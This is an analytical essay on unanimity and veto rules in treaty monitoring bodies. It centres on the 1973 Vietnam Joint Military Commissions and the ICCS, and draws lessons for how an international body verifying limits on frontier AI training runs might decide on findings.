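# Unanimity in monitoring commissions: the Vietnam ceasefire bodies of 1973 and the verification of AI agreements

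## What a monitoring commission decides, and where a member can block it

A monitoring commission checks whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Its members can be the parties, outside states, or officials of an international organisation. The Paris Agreement of January 1973, under which American forces left Vietnam, created Joint Military Commissions (JMCs) of the warring parties and an International Commission of Control and Supervision (ICCS) of four outside states. Both worked by unanimity, so every member had to agree before the body could act. Both formally found few violations, although the fighting continued.

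Researchers have proposed international bodies to inspect the data centres where companies train the most capable AI systems. Whoever drafts such an agreement has to settle how the inspecting body makes decisions, including whether any one member can block a finding. A commission makes several decisions between a complaint and a consequence, and a member may be able to block any of them. The Vietnam record seems to warn against giving each member a veto, though that depends on which of these decisions the veto actually blocked.

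### Six steps from complaint to response

In an invented case, two countries, Arden and Brell, have agreed to keep artillery away from the river between them. Arden complains that shells from the Brell side have hit a market. Four outside states, including an ally of Brell, sit on the commission, and all four must agree at every step.

1. Opening an investigation. The ally calls the complaint too vague to take up. Nobody looks, and outsiders have only Arden's word that anything happened.
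2. Getting access. The commission has opened a case, but the ally will not agree to send a team to the gun positions. The file now holds an unanswered question, and the tracks of the guns are washing away.
3. Establishing facts. A team has measured the craters. The ally disputes that they are fresh. The photographs sit in the team's files, and the commission as a body has accepted nothing.
4. Naming the responsible party. All four members accept that eleven shells fell on Tuesday afternoon. The ally will not accept that Brell's gunners fired them.
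5. Issuing a report. In private the ally's delegate concedes that it was Brell, and then declines to sign. The text stays in a drawer, or leaks.
6. Choosing a response. The published report names Brell. The ally blocks a demand that Brell pull back its guns, but Arden's friends can still cite the report and impose penalties of their own.

The earlier a member blocks the process, the less anyone outside the commission learns. Other governments can still use the commission's finding if a member blocks only the last step, but they have just an allegation if it blocks the first. Access differs from the other steps because Brell can prevent it without a vote, by closing the bridge. A commission that decided by majority could be stopped the same way, so a failed inspection is weak evidence about a voting rule unless it is known who stopped the inspectors and how.

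### Decision rules and defaults

A finding is a commission's formal statement that a party broke the agreement. In the example, the commission has a finding only after the fifth step. The decision rule is the share of members who must agree before a commission can act, such as a majority or all of them. Unanimity requires every member to agree, so each one has a veto.

Consensus differs slightly from unanimity in that a decision stands if no member objects. According to InforMEA, an online reference on environmental treaties, the presiding officer listens to the discussion, asks whether there is consensus, and declares the matter decided if nobody formally objects. *The meaning of consensus in the context of multilateral disarmament* (2026) reports that states joining a consensus often hold reservations and use an "explanation of vote" to put them on record. A reluctant member can therefore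 let a decision through without endorsing it, but a single member can still block a decision under either rule.

Written voting rules are also a poor guide to how delegates decide. Almost all international organisations have formal voting rules in their charters, but many often decide without a vote (Lockwood Payton 2010). According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), disarmament negotiators working under UN auspices have traditionally sought consensus, whatever the formal rule of their body.

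The default, meaning what happens when the members do not agree, can matter as much as the decision rule. For example, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty system that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel's report on a dispute took effect only if there was a consensus to adopt it. In practice, a dissatisfied party could prevent adoption, as Palmeter and Mavroidis (2012) explain in *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*. The accused government could also block the creation of the panel, as *Anatomy of the WTO Impasse* recounts, so it held a veto at the first and fifth of the six steps. *Arrested Norm Development* starts from the European Economic Community's admission in 1988 that a disputing party's veto over the report might seem "illogical".

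Under GATT, the losing side could block a panel's report, yet GATT still resolved a fair number of disputes. The governments that founded the WTO reversed the default. A panel now goes ahead, and its report stands, unless every member, including the government that won, agrees to stop it. The losing government can therefore no longer block a report alone, although the WTO's dispute rules still provide for decisions "by consensus".

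A blocked decision may instead move to another forum. In March 2013 Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the text of the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and a few days later the UN General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions (*What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?*). Drafters can also make a refusal to cooperate count against the state that refuses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors may presume a violation when a state will not cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that a treaty may define the refusal as a violation of procedure.

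### Why states ask for a veto, and what it costs

Inspectors enter military bases and read files that a government shows to nobody else, so governments demand a veto partly to protect their sovereignty. The Paris Agreement bound the ICCS to respect the sovereignty of South Vietnam. The same worry appears in work on AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) discusses international search warrants and suggests that a judge appointed with the host country's consent might approve them. The aim is to avoid both lax self-policing and overreach by foreign authorities.

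States also fear false accusations, because a hostile majority could issue a finding based on thin evidence, and a finding can justify sanctions or the other side's return to war. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose secrets and concentrate power, and one of their safeguards requires several parties to approve any enforcement action. Such a rule restrains the sixth step without necessarily giving anyone power over the first five.

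A veto can also help persuade governments to join an agreement. In 1963 the nuclear powers failed to agree on a complete test ban, and their treaty left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive verification. An article in War on the Rocks recommends this episode to anyone designing limits on AI. It supports the argument for a veto only indirectly, because the dispute was about intrusion and not votes. But a government that expects to lose votes on inspections of its own territory can similarly stay outside the agreement, leaving the commission with nothing to inspect. A unanimous finding also carries unusual weight because the accused party's friends have endorsed it.

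Under unanimity, the accused party or a friendly member can block a finding. Members who expect a block may soften the text until it names nobody, and complainants may stop bringing cases. A violator often needs only to delay a finding, because evidence decays. Members might use the veto sparingly. According to Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, WTO members were expected to block decisions only when a vital national interest was at stake. Such restraint has limits even in trade. In February 2025, members blocked the addition of an agreement on electronic commerce to the WTO's rules. Restraint offers even less protection in a ceasefire or an arms agreement, because a government accused of cheating can nearly always claim that a vital interest is at stake.

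Much therefore depends on who holds the veto. A signatory that sits on the commission votes on its own conduct, while an outside state has less to lose from an honest finding, though it may want to protect an ally.

### The Paris Agreement in outline

Four parties signed in Paris on 27 January 1973: the United States, South Vietnam, North Vietnam and the Provisional Revolutionary Government, as the southern communist insurgents, the Viet Cong, had called themselves since 1969. *Agreement on Ending the War and Restoring Peace in Vietnam* (1973), printed in the Department of State Bulletin, set a ceasefire to begin at midnight Greenwich time. The forces of the two South Vietnamese parties would stay where they were, and the parties would settle later who controlled which area. The United States had sixty days to withdraw its troops and advisers and dismantle its bases. The parties were to return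 captured soldiers and foreign civilians over the same period, at least as fast as the withdrawal proceeded. A Four-Party Joint Military Commission (JMC) of all the signatories was to coordinate the withdrawal and the returns, then close after the sixty days. A Two-Party JMC of the two South Vietnamese parties was to carry on afterwards. Canada, Hungary, Indonesia and Poland made up the International Commission of Control and Supervision (ICCS), which had its headquarters in Saigon. The signatories therefore held the veto in the JMCs, while the veto in the ICCS belonged to four states that had not signed the agreement.

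The ceasefire failed, and North Vietnam conquered the South in April 1975. Michaels (2018), in *Elite Bargains and Political Deals Project*, a case study for the British government, attributes the failure to politics. He argues that the agreement froze the conflict pending later negotiations and left the underlying dispute unresolved, and that the main participants expected at best a respite. If he is right, no voting rule would have saved the peace. A different rule might still have produced more findings, since a commission can report accurately on a ceasefire even if it collapses.

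### What inspectors of an AI training run would look at

A training run is the computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. A frontier run produces a model among the most capable of its day, and it has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning then teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

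A run's size is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are roughly the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that an agreement could set its threshold either in total FLOP or in FLOP per second, which measures speed. The European Union's AI Act uses a total, placing extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the American AI Diffusion Framework set a threshold of 10^26 (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 of them would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and pass the European threshold in about 29 days and the American one in more than nine months.

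Baker and colleagues single out two dangers that might lead states to limit or watch such runs. Advanced systems could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, and people could lose control of the systems. A state that holds back alone may fall behind, so each would want evidence that the others are holding back too. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western authors, argues that verification could allow China and the United States to cooperate on more issues. The rule being verified might be a limit on training or something milder, such as a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before its wide release.

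Inspectors could begin by visiting data centres, counting the chips and using cameras to show that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think these measures could start at once if governments granted access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to give continuous coverage. Between visits, instruments could record power use, heat and network traffic, all of which appear in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could distinguish a forbidden run from permitted work if a well-resourced state tried to disguise it.

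Logs would allow a stricter check, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator records what its chips did. Inspectors rerun a sample of the recorded jobs to see whether the results match, then add up the hours to check whether enough chip time is missing to hide a large run. The reruns require a computer that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Code is even more sensitive. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a developer's code and report only the facts that bear on compliance, so that human inspectors never see the trade secrets. Someone would then have to check that the reviewing system was competent and that nobody had tricked it.

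Hidden machines are harder to monitor than the declared ones discussed so far. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly the 10,000 chips in the calculation above, but perhaps to miss smaller ones. They also cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but placed only 15 per cent in identified facilities, though it searched only large sites. Small experiments can escape notice. Scher cites an estimate that developers found about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing capacity than eight H100s.

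A FLOP threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. First, more models cross it as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would be above the European line by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle many models or keep raising the threshold. Second, developers learn to train capable models with less computation. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some frontier models, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for agreements that rely on counting computation, because a smaller and less visible cluster might now be enough to train a frontier model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining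 loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan points out that this measure does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage.

Inspectors would therefore often have to interpret evidence, such as a log that leaves some chip time unexplained or a power trace that fits two kinds of work. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an AI agreement into its rules, the institution that enforces them and the technical mechanisms, but analyse only the mechanisms. Scher treats the design of the inspecting body as a mainly political matter and leaves it open. Neither paper specifies how many members would have to agree before unexplained chip time became a finding.

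## The Joint Military Commissions of 1973

The warring parties themselves were the ceasefire's first inspectors. Article 16 of the Agreement required the Four-Party JMC to operate by "consultations and unanimity", so each signatory, including the Provisional Revolutionary Government (PRG), could veto complaints about its own troops. When the four disagreed, the matter went by default to the ICCS, which also needed unanimity.

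### The rules on paper

Besides the withdrawal and the return of prisoners, Article 16 made the Four-Party Commission responsible for the ceasefire, the dismantling of American and allied bases, and the search for information about the missing. Article 17 assigned the longer-term work to the Two-Party JMC. Through it, the Saigon government and the PRG were to take over responsibility for the ceasefire, settle which areas each controlled, supervise a ban on bringing in new troops and weapons, arrange the release of Vietnamese civilian prisoners, and discuss cuts in their armies. Article 17 does not mention unanimity, but a two-member body can act only when both members agree.

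A protocol printed with the Agreement in the Department of State Bulletin added the working rules. "In application of the principle of unanimity", neither commission had a chairman, and any representative could call a meeting. Any one party could therefore always raise a complaint, but nobody could end a procedural dispute by ruling on it.

The protocol also required the Four-Party Commission to "deter and detect violations" and to send joint teams "without delay" to investigate alleged violations anywhere in South Vietnam. But the commission acted only when all four parties agreed, and no party had a right to send a team by itself. A team was to investigate the allegation and help the parties prevent a repetition, but the protocol did not require anyone to name whoever was responsible.

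The commission had three levels, with equal numbers from each party at every one.

| Level | Where | People per party | Due after the ceasefire began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central commission | Saigon | 59 | 24 hours |
| Seven regional commissions | Hue, Danang, Pleiku, Phan Thiet, Bien Hoa, My Tho, Can Tho | 112 (16 at each) | 48 hours |
| 26 local teams | Places from Quang Tri in the north to Quan Long in the south | 104 (4 on each) | 15 days |
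| Support staff and guards | All levels | up to 550 | |

That comes to 825 people for each party and 3,300 in total, the maximum the protocol allowed. The local teams were to share their sites with 26 ICCS teams. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and The War in Vietnam, 1971–1973* (Webb and Poole, 2007) describes these sites as places where opposing forces were in contact or where violations seemed most likely.

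### A complaint from Kontum

Suppose that in March 1973 Saigon's officers at Kontum, in the Central Highlands, complain that North Vietnamese guns have shelled a village. The local team should have sixteen members, four from each party, and any of them can call a meeting at once. The North Vietnamese members can stay away, or come and argue that the complaint does not merit a visit. If they agree to a visit and the village lies behind their lines, the team needs their commanders to hold fire while its helicopter lands. The protocol obliged every party to protect the teams, but only the party holding the ground could do so.

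If the team reaches the site and measures the craters, but its North Vietnamese members do not accept that the shells came from their side, the case goes up to the regional commission at Pleiku, which supervises the local teams. Officers of the same government hold the same veto there, and a North Vietnamese general sits above them in Saigon. Sending the case up could therefore help only if Hanoi's generals wanted a settlement more than its majors did.

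As a last resort, the Agreement sent disagreements to the ICCS, but it did not specify who would refer them. The JMC could also ask the ICCS to observe something in particular, but it could make that request as a body only with the accused party's consent. Of the six steps from complaint to response, the accused party could block any of the first five, and it could deny access without a vote. It had little to block at the sixth because the protocol gave the commission no penalties to impose. Saigon could have blocked a PRG complaint about its own troops in the same ways.

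### The withdrawal and the prisoners

The Four-Party Commission first met on the morning of 29 January. By then, according to a Department of Defense status report, sixteen North Vietnamese and six PRG representatives were in Saigon, and two American transport planes had gone to Hanoi to fetch another 150 North Vietnamese. Much of what is known about the next two months comes from the American delegation's closing message, which is one party's account of the other three. Thomas (1975) reproduces the message in *Negotiating with the North Vietnamese*. Thomas, an American major who later served on the staff of a successor body, cautions that all his secondary sources were American too.

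The commission did best with the exchange of troop withdrawals for prisoners. The Americans were to leave in four fifteen-day phases and tell the commission roughly how many troops would go in each. Webb and Poole record that Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the Agreement for the United States, expected the prisoners to come back at about the same intervals in roughly equal groups. Each side would therefore give up part of what it held and see what it got in return before deciding whether to continue.

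North Vietnam and the Provisional Revolutionary Government (PRG) conceded in conversation that the release of American prisoners depended only on the American withdrawal, but they also tried to tie it to Saigon's release of captured PRG soldiers and Vietnamese civilians. The United States responded by suspending the third phase of its withdrawal. According to The VVA Veteran, a veterans' magazine, the halt ended on 4 March, after four days in which American ships had also stopped clearing mines from Haiphong harbour. That day North Vietnam released 106 Americans and two Thais at an airfield outside Hanoi. The PRG released another 30 Americans, two West Germans and two Filipinos the next day.

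The second dispute concerned Americans held in Laos by the Pathet Lao, the communist movement there. On 22 March the American delegation told the North Vietnamese that no more troops would leave until it had a firm date, time and place for the prisoners' release and the first group was physically in American custody. Hanoi replied that this was a matter of Laotian sovereignty and had nothing to do with the withdrawal. Four days later it reported that the Pathet Lao had decided to release the prisoners in Hanoi on 28 March. The last phase of the withdrawal began on 27 March, after the PRG had freed the prisoners it held, and ended on 29 March, after North Vietnam had released the last of its prisoners.

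By then every American and third-country prisoner on the lists exchanged in Paris, including names added later, had come home. The two South Vietnamese parties had also returned each other's listed soldiers, except those who refused to go back. The American delegation had helped negotiate the schedules and provide transport. The lists limited what anyone could check, however. The Americans could count the men who got off the aeroplanes, but when they asked informally about others who had never been listed, they made no progress.

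When the Americans thought that Hanoi was evading its obligation, they stopped the withdrawal without asking the commission to declare a violation, which Hanoi would have vetoed. North Vietnam argued that the commission should "control and supervise" the withdrawal, but in practice the American command planned and carried it out while the commission observed. Because the commission had less authority over the troops, it also had fewer decisions to make that a party could block.

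In the dispute over bases, the United States was the party accused of a violation. Thomas explains that American officials had foreseen a problem with the duty to dismantle their bases, so before the ceasefire they formally transferred all their installations to the Saigon government, which then lent the property back. When the question came up in the commission, the American delegation answered that the United States no longer owned any bases to dismantle. North Vietnam publicly accused it of breaking the "spirit" and "intent" of the Agreement, an accusation it often repeated later, but did not pursue the matter in the commission. The United States could have vetoed a finding against it, but Hanoi never pressed for one, so the veto was not tested on this point.

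### The missing teams and the ceasefire

The commission's field organisation was barely set up. The United States and South Vietnam sent people to every site. North Vietnam at first staffed all seven regional headquarters but only five of the 26 local sites. In early March it withdrew from two of the regions and all five local sites, alleging a lack of security. The PRG did less, and after sixty days it had fully staffed one region and sent liaison officers to four others.

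According to the American message, the PRG first objected to poor facilities, weak security, and a lack of immunities and privileges. After the delegations resolved these points, it still did not deploy, in some cases because it considered the sites badly placed. The American delegation evidently regarded these objections as excuses. They may partly have been, but the regional headquarters were in towns held by the Saigon government, so PRG officers would have lived under the guard of the army they were fighting. Whatever the motive, a team could not jointly investigate complaints with half of its members absent, so neither absent party had to cast a veto to block an investigation.

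The American message names two ceasefire cases in which North Vietnam and the PRG did not allow a complete investigation. One concerned a CH-47, an American-built transport helicopter, and the other Sa Huynh, on the central coast. The message mentions no investigation that the commission completed and no finding against anyone. Both cases failed during access or fact-finding. The American delegation blamed obstruction by the other side in the field and did not mention a vote.

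The commission acted collectively on the ceasefire once, on 17 February, when all four parties appealed to their high commands to order an end to the fighting. According to the American delegation, ground clashes then fell significantly and shelling fell somewhat. Fighting in March was well below the level just before and just after the ceasefire date. The appeal may have helped, though the fighting could also have subsided because each side had finished seizing what land it could. On 3 March the United States proposed a second appeal, which would have called for opposing commanders to meet, but the four parties could not agree on a text. The unanimity requirement therefore blocked the appeal, though the protocol had already required commanders in direct contact to meet from the moment the ceasefire began.

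The delegation claimed success in all its major tasks except "a fully effective cease-fire". It also reported in its message that a total ceasefire never took effect. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Vietnam* dates the start of what could be called a third Indochina war to immediately after the Agreement.

### The Two-Party Commission

The Two-Party Commission was supposed to start organising within a day of the ceasefire. Its members were reluctant to start work while the Four-Party Commission still existed. The heads of the two delegations, General Tran Van Tra for the PRG and General Pham Quoc Thuan for Saigon, first met only on 29 March. They planned delegations of 1,200 to 1,500 people each, well above the 825 that each party could have had on the Four-Party Commission.

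The departing Americans were fairly hopeful. They reported in a message that both Vietnamese parties expected to get more done in a simpler body and seemed able to talk to each other. But they also reported that Saigon would not concede matters that the PRG believed the Agreement had already granted it. With no third member to interpret the text, a dispute over what the parties had agreed could be as hard to settle as the original negotiation.

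The Agreement set a looser standard for civilian prisoners than for captured soldiers, requiring the two parties to "do their utmost" to settle the question within ninety days. On 2 May, a few days after that period ended, gunners fired on two peacekeeping helicopters over PRG territory, and an exchange of civilian prisoners was suspended, according to The Washington Post's *Two Truce Copters Shot at in VC Area* (1973). A PRG communiqué acknowledged that its forces had fired on an aircraft in the area. Nine days later, communist anti-aircraft fire hit two JMC helicopters carrying ten of the PRG's own liaison officers near An Loc, according to the Vietnam Helicopter Pilots Association's *JMC report information* (2025). The PRG's leaders can hardly have wanted this, so some failures of access in 1973 may have come from poor control over distant gun crews rather than a decision to obstruct.

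The ceasefire had no agreed map. Until the Two-Party Commission settled who held what, each side could describe an advance as the recovery of its own ground. Neither side's plan depended on winning a case before the commission. When Kissinger met the North Vietnamese negotiator Le Duc Tho near Paris in May, Tho wanted Saigon's troops to leave all the areas they had retaken from the communists, who had seized them at the start of the ceasefire, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Saigon was also pushing outwards. After the ceasefire, its army set up an outpost on the previously unoccupied mountain of Bach Ma, and communist forces drove it off in October, according to *No Peace, No Honor*. The book also quotes a communist directive to "force the enemy to implement, step by step, the ceasefire agreement" by mobilising crowds.

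Kissinger and Tho, who had negotiated the Agreement, drafted a joint communiqué to restore the ceasefire, but President Thieu of South Vietnam refused to accept it. Nixon wrote to him on 12 June that continued refusal would reduce American support to "marginal humanitarian necessities", and Saigon's representative signed the next day. A powerful ally can therefore overcome a veto by threatening the government that holds it, but in this case the signature changed little. By December, when Kissinger met Tho again, both sides had consistently broken the ceasefire, and Kissinger believed that Saigon was gaining territory. In a broadcast that November, a South Vietnamese military spokesman had threatened operations "deep into their sanctuaries" to punish PRG violations. Saigon had evidently stopped relying on a joint commission to judge violations.

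### The team for the missing

One part of the four-party arrangement survived. On 28 March the Four-Party Commission approved a Four-Party Joint Military Team to carry out Article 8(b), under which the parties were to help each other find the graves of the dead and trace the missing. The same four governments were represented on it. Thomas worked in its fifteen-member American delegation until January 1974.

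The Americans' first priority was to recover the bodies of 70 prisoners who, according to North Vietnam and the PRG, had died in captivity. Of these bodies, 23 were in North Vietnam and 47 were in PRG areas of the South. The delegation visited the 23 graves in the North within 45 days, but North Vietnam did not return the bodies until March 1974. The PRG never returned the other 47. Neither North Vietnam nor the PRG supplied information about Americans believed to have been captured alive. The team never agreed on how to search crash sites, although a few more bodies were found.

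Searching without such an agreement was dangerous. On 15 December 1973, guerrillas ambushed a search party that had landed in three helicopters in an overgrown rice paddy about twelve miles from Saigon, killing the American officer in charge and a Vietnamese pilot. Reuters (1974) reported that the American was the first U.S. officer killed in South Vietnam since the ceasefire. In June 1974 North Vietnam and the PRG stopped attending the team's meetings, and the negotiations ended.

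Thomas does not blame the decision rule. He writes that North Vietnam could delay almost at will because time favoured it, while the Americans felt pressed to show progress. The American delegation also had little freedom to bargain over matters outside Article 8(b), such as cemeteries, civilian detainees, or the PRG's own dead. Above all, the concessions that might have brought the bodies home would have improved North Vietnam's chances of winning the war, and Washington put its support for Saigon first.

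### Why the exchange worked and the ceasefire did not

Under the same unanimity rule, the same parties completed the withdrawal and the prisoner exchange in about sixty days but never established a ceasefire. Unanimity alone cannot explain both results. Thomas offers a better explanation, that both sides stood to gain from the withdrawal and the exchange and so had a reason to carry out the agreed terms instead of reopening them.

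The details of the exchange support his view. Hanoi wanted American troops out and Washington wanted its prisoners back, and both could be done in stages. An American officer at the airfield could count released prisoners, and North Vietnamese officers could watch American soldiers leave, so neither government had to trust the other's reports. If one side stalled, the other could stop within hours and resume just as quickly. Under these conditions, a veto in the commission was almost no use to a side that cheated, because the other side could respond without the commission's permission.

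A ceasefire offered few of these advantages. After a night of shelling, the two sides could disagree about who had fired first and, without an agreed map, about whose village it was. The injured side's obvious response, shelling back, was another violation. Each Vietnamese side also valued territory more than a reputation for compliance. In February 1973 Kissinger warned Nixon, in a report quoted by the State Department, that North Vietnam might release the prisoners and wait for the Americans to finish leaving before it showed its real intentions. He thought Hanoi might instead broadly honour the Agreement, or try to do both.

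Washington still had some leverage after 29 March. It was still clearing the mines and holding out the prospect of economic aid, which Kissinger thought Hanoi wanted badly. At the end of April it cut off the mine clearance and the economic talks and resumed reconnaissance flights over the North to press Hanoi. These measures helped produce the June communiqué, but no lasting ceasefire. Holding something the other side wants is evidently not enough if the other side gains more by cheating or can plausibly deny doing so.

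The team for the missing kept the same members and the unanimity rule. But the Americans no longer had an army to withdraw in return, and they waited nearly a year for 23 bodies whose graves they had already seen. The comparison is imperfect because the team also had a vaguer mandate and no deadline, but it suggests that having something to exchange on both sides mattered more than anything in the procedure.

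A majority vote would probably not have produced more findings in these bodies. The United States and South Vietnam stood on one side of the Four-Party Commission, and North Vietnam and the PRG on the other. A serious complaint would usually have split them two against two, so requiring three votes would have prevented a finding nearly as often as requiring four. In the Two-Party Commission, a majority required both votes. The obstacle was the membership, since every seat belonged to a party to the war and no outsider could break a tie.

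Letting any single party send a joint team would have changed more. The Americans could then have insisted on finishing the investigation at Sa Huynh without first getting Hanoi's consent in Saigon. They would still have needed safe passage from the troops on the ground. But a refusal would have put the blame on the party that turned the team away, whereas a deadlock in the commission made all four parties look equally responsible.

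## The International Commission of Control and Supervision, 1973 to 1975

The ICCS consisted of four outside states, but it too could act only when all its members agreed. Two came from each side of the Cold War. Canada belonged to NATO and Indonesia had an anti-communist government, while Hungary and Poland were allies of the Soviet Union.

### Article 18 and the protocol

The commission's rules come from Article 18 of the Agreement and a separate protocol, both printed in the Department of State Bulletin. The commission reported to all four signatories on the American withdrawal, the bases, the prisoners of war, and, while the Four-Party JMC existed, the ceasefire. It reported only to the two South Vietnamese parties on the ceasefire after the Four-Party JMC ended, the ban on new troops and weapons, civilian prisoners, cuts in the two armies, and the promised elections. An ordinary report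 about tanks arriving from the North would therefore have gone only to Saigon and the PRG, although the protocol required reports of "serious" violations to go to all four signatories. The commission was not responsible for monitoring the search for the missing or the Agreement's clauses on Laos and Cambodia, through which Hanoi moved troops and supplies.

Under Article 2 of the protocol, the commission "shall investigate" violations at the request of either JMC or any single party, or when it had "other adequate grounds" to think a violation had occurred. Saigon could thus request an investigation without the PRG's consent. It is less clear whether the four members then had to vote. Article 2 seems to require an investigation once a request is made, but Article 18 required the commission to operate by unanimity and made no exception for opening a case. A member who wanted to stop an investigation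 could argue that all four had to agree there was something to investigate, and the protocol gave nobody the authority to settle that argument.

Under Article 3, if the commission found a serious violation or a threat to peace that it could not handle itself, it was to tell the four signatories so that they could consult. It could not impose penalties. A report needed the agreement of all four members. If they disagreed, the commission had to forward their separate views, but these "shall not be considered as reports of the Commission". Poland could therefore block a finding in Saigon's favor, but it could not stop Canada from putting on record that Saigon was right. As long as someone had gone out and collected the facts, the signatories would still learn much the same facts, though with less authority behind them.

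Article 9 required the commission and each of its teams to act as "a single body" with representatives of all four members, and each member had to keep its people present at every level. This stopped two members from speaking for the commission on their own, but it also allowed any delegation to disable a team by staying away. The absent member would be breaking the protocol, which required it to send a replacement at once, but the protocol did not authorise the remaining members to proceed without it.

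Each member supplied 290 people, or 1,160 in all. In each contingent, 27 people worked at headquarters in Saigon, 35 in seven regional teams, 112 in 55 smaller teams and 116 in support. Twelve of the smaller teams were to watch ports, border crossings and other places where weapons might enter, and seven were to observe the release of prisoners. Under Article 10, the teams were entitled to protection and whatever movement their work "reasonably required". The party concerned had to provide a liaison officer, and the other party's officer could also attend if he did not delay the investigation.

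The funding clause shows that the drafters could write a default that held despite a veto. Each of the four signatories paid 23 per cent of the common costs and each commission member paid 2 per cent, and all four signatories had to approve the budget. If they could not agree on a new budget, they would keep funding the commission at the old level, excluding one-off purchases and installation. A government that withheld approval could therefore freeze the budget but not close the commission. The protocol had no similar default for investigations, such as a rule that a team would set out within two days unless all four members objected.

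Members could also leave on three months' notice under Article 17, but the four signatories had to agree on a replacement, so any one of them could veto a candidate.

### Where the reports went

Canada had served on the previous commission in Vietnam since 1954 and had little wish to repeat the experience. *Canada's Reluctant Participation in the International Commission for Control and Supervision* (Dai, 1974) reports that American and Canadian ministers discussed a new commission as early as October 1972. The historian Brendan Kelly describes Canada's conditions in his introduction to *Supervising a Peace that Never Was*, a collection of diplomats' recollections edited by Lansdowne, Etheridge and Calvert (2023). Canada wanted a commission with a reasonable chance of working, full freedom of movement, and a "continuing political authority" to receive its reports. Mitchell Sharp, the Canadian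 foreign minister, told Parliament that this authority had to be an international body other than the warring parties.

Twelve governments met in Paris from 26 February to 2 March 1973: the four signatories, the four commission members, Britain, China, France and the Soviet Union. Canada proposed linking the commission to the United Nations. According to Dai, who draws on press reports, the United States generally supported the idea, while North Vietnam and the PRG insisted that the belligerents remain responsible for the ceasefire.

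Under the conference's final Act, reprinted in *Text of Declaration by Paris Conference on Vietnam* (1973), the commission sent its reports and views directly only to the signatories. The Act made the signatories responsible, "either individually or through joint action", for promptly forwarding them to the other governments and to the UN Secretary-General. This was a significant concession because a single signatory could forward a document, so Hanoi could not keep one from London or Beijing if Saigon also had a copy. The Act covered "views" as well as reports, so documents could be forwarded even when the commission's four members disagreed.

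The governments that received the commission's reports had no duty to act on them. The conference could meet again if the United States and North Vietnam jointly asked, or if any six of the twelve parties did. Six of the parties were communist and six were not, so either camp could recall the conference without the other, but only if all six of its governments joined the request.

Sharp told Parliament that the Act was the most Canada could have obtained, and that the commission's documents would at least leave "the closed circuit of the belligerents". A British minister told the House of Commons on 5 March that the Canadians "were not entirely happy" with the reporting arrangements, and that Canada would review its membership after March (Hansard, 1973).

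Governments could also accuse each other without the commission. This avoided the veto, but the accusations carried only the authority of the government making them. On 24 April Washington and Hanoi each sent a note to the parties to the Act, and Dai summarises both notes. The United States accused North Vietnam of sending at least 30,000 troops, 400 tanks and armoured vehicles, and 300 artillery pieces into the South. Hanoi accused the United States of leaving weapons and bases behind, stalling on mine clearance, bombing Laos and Cambodia, and disguising soldiers as civilian advisers. The State Department's later history broadly repeats the American figures and adds that the forces of both Vietnamese sides broke the ceasefire hundreds of times that spring.

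### The record of Canada's six months

The usual figures come from the Government of Canada's *Operation GALLANT*, an official summary of the Canadian mission. In the first six months, at least 18,000 reported violations caused 76,000 casualties, only about 4,000 fewer than in the last six months of open war. The commission dealt with 1,081 complaints in that time, 95 per cent of them from South Vietnam.

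The summary contradicts itself about these complaints. It first states that the commission "investigated" all 1,081, and then that "few were investigated" because Polish or Hungarian members so often decided that the South Vietnamese were to blame and that further inquiry was pointless. The second statement is more credible because it includes a reason and fits what Canadian officials complained about at the time. The 1,081 should therefore count as complaints received. The number that led to a visit by a full four-member team is uncertain, and the number of agreed reports was small.

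Dai quotes a statement to the commission in which Michel Gauvin, who led the Canadian delegation, described one refusal. Two delegates would not agree to an investigation because, they argued, there was "no adequate evidence" to justify one. Gauvin replied that the commission had again failed to take "the mandatory action required of it". The wording of Article 2 supports him. It lists requests from the parties and then any case with "other adequate grounds", and the word "other" implies that a party's request was already an adequate ground. The two delegates were demanding evidence that the investigation was meant to find. But they could cite the unanimity clause in Article 18, and no court could rule that they had misread the protocol.

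This description of the Polish and Hungarian position is Canadian, but the two delegations had something of a case. A commission that took up every request would have spent about 95 percent of its time on accusations from one government. The complaints also don't measure who was cheating, because Saigon filed them to build an international record of communist attacks, while the PRG, which had barely staffed the joint commissions, made little use of this one either. Both sides were breaking the ceasefire, so a caseload made up almost entirely of Saigon's complaints would have produced a misleading picture even if every investigation had been honest.

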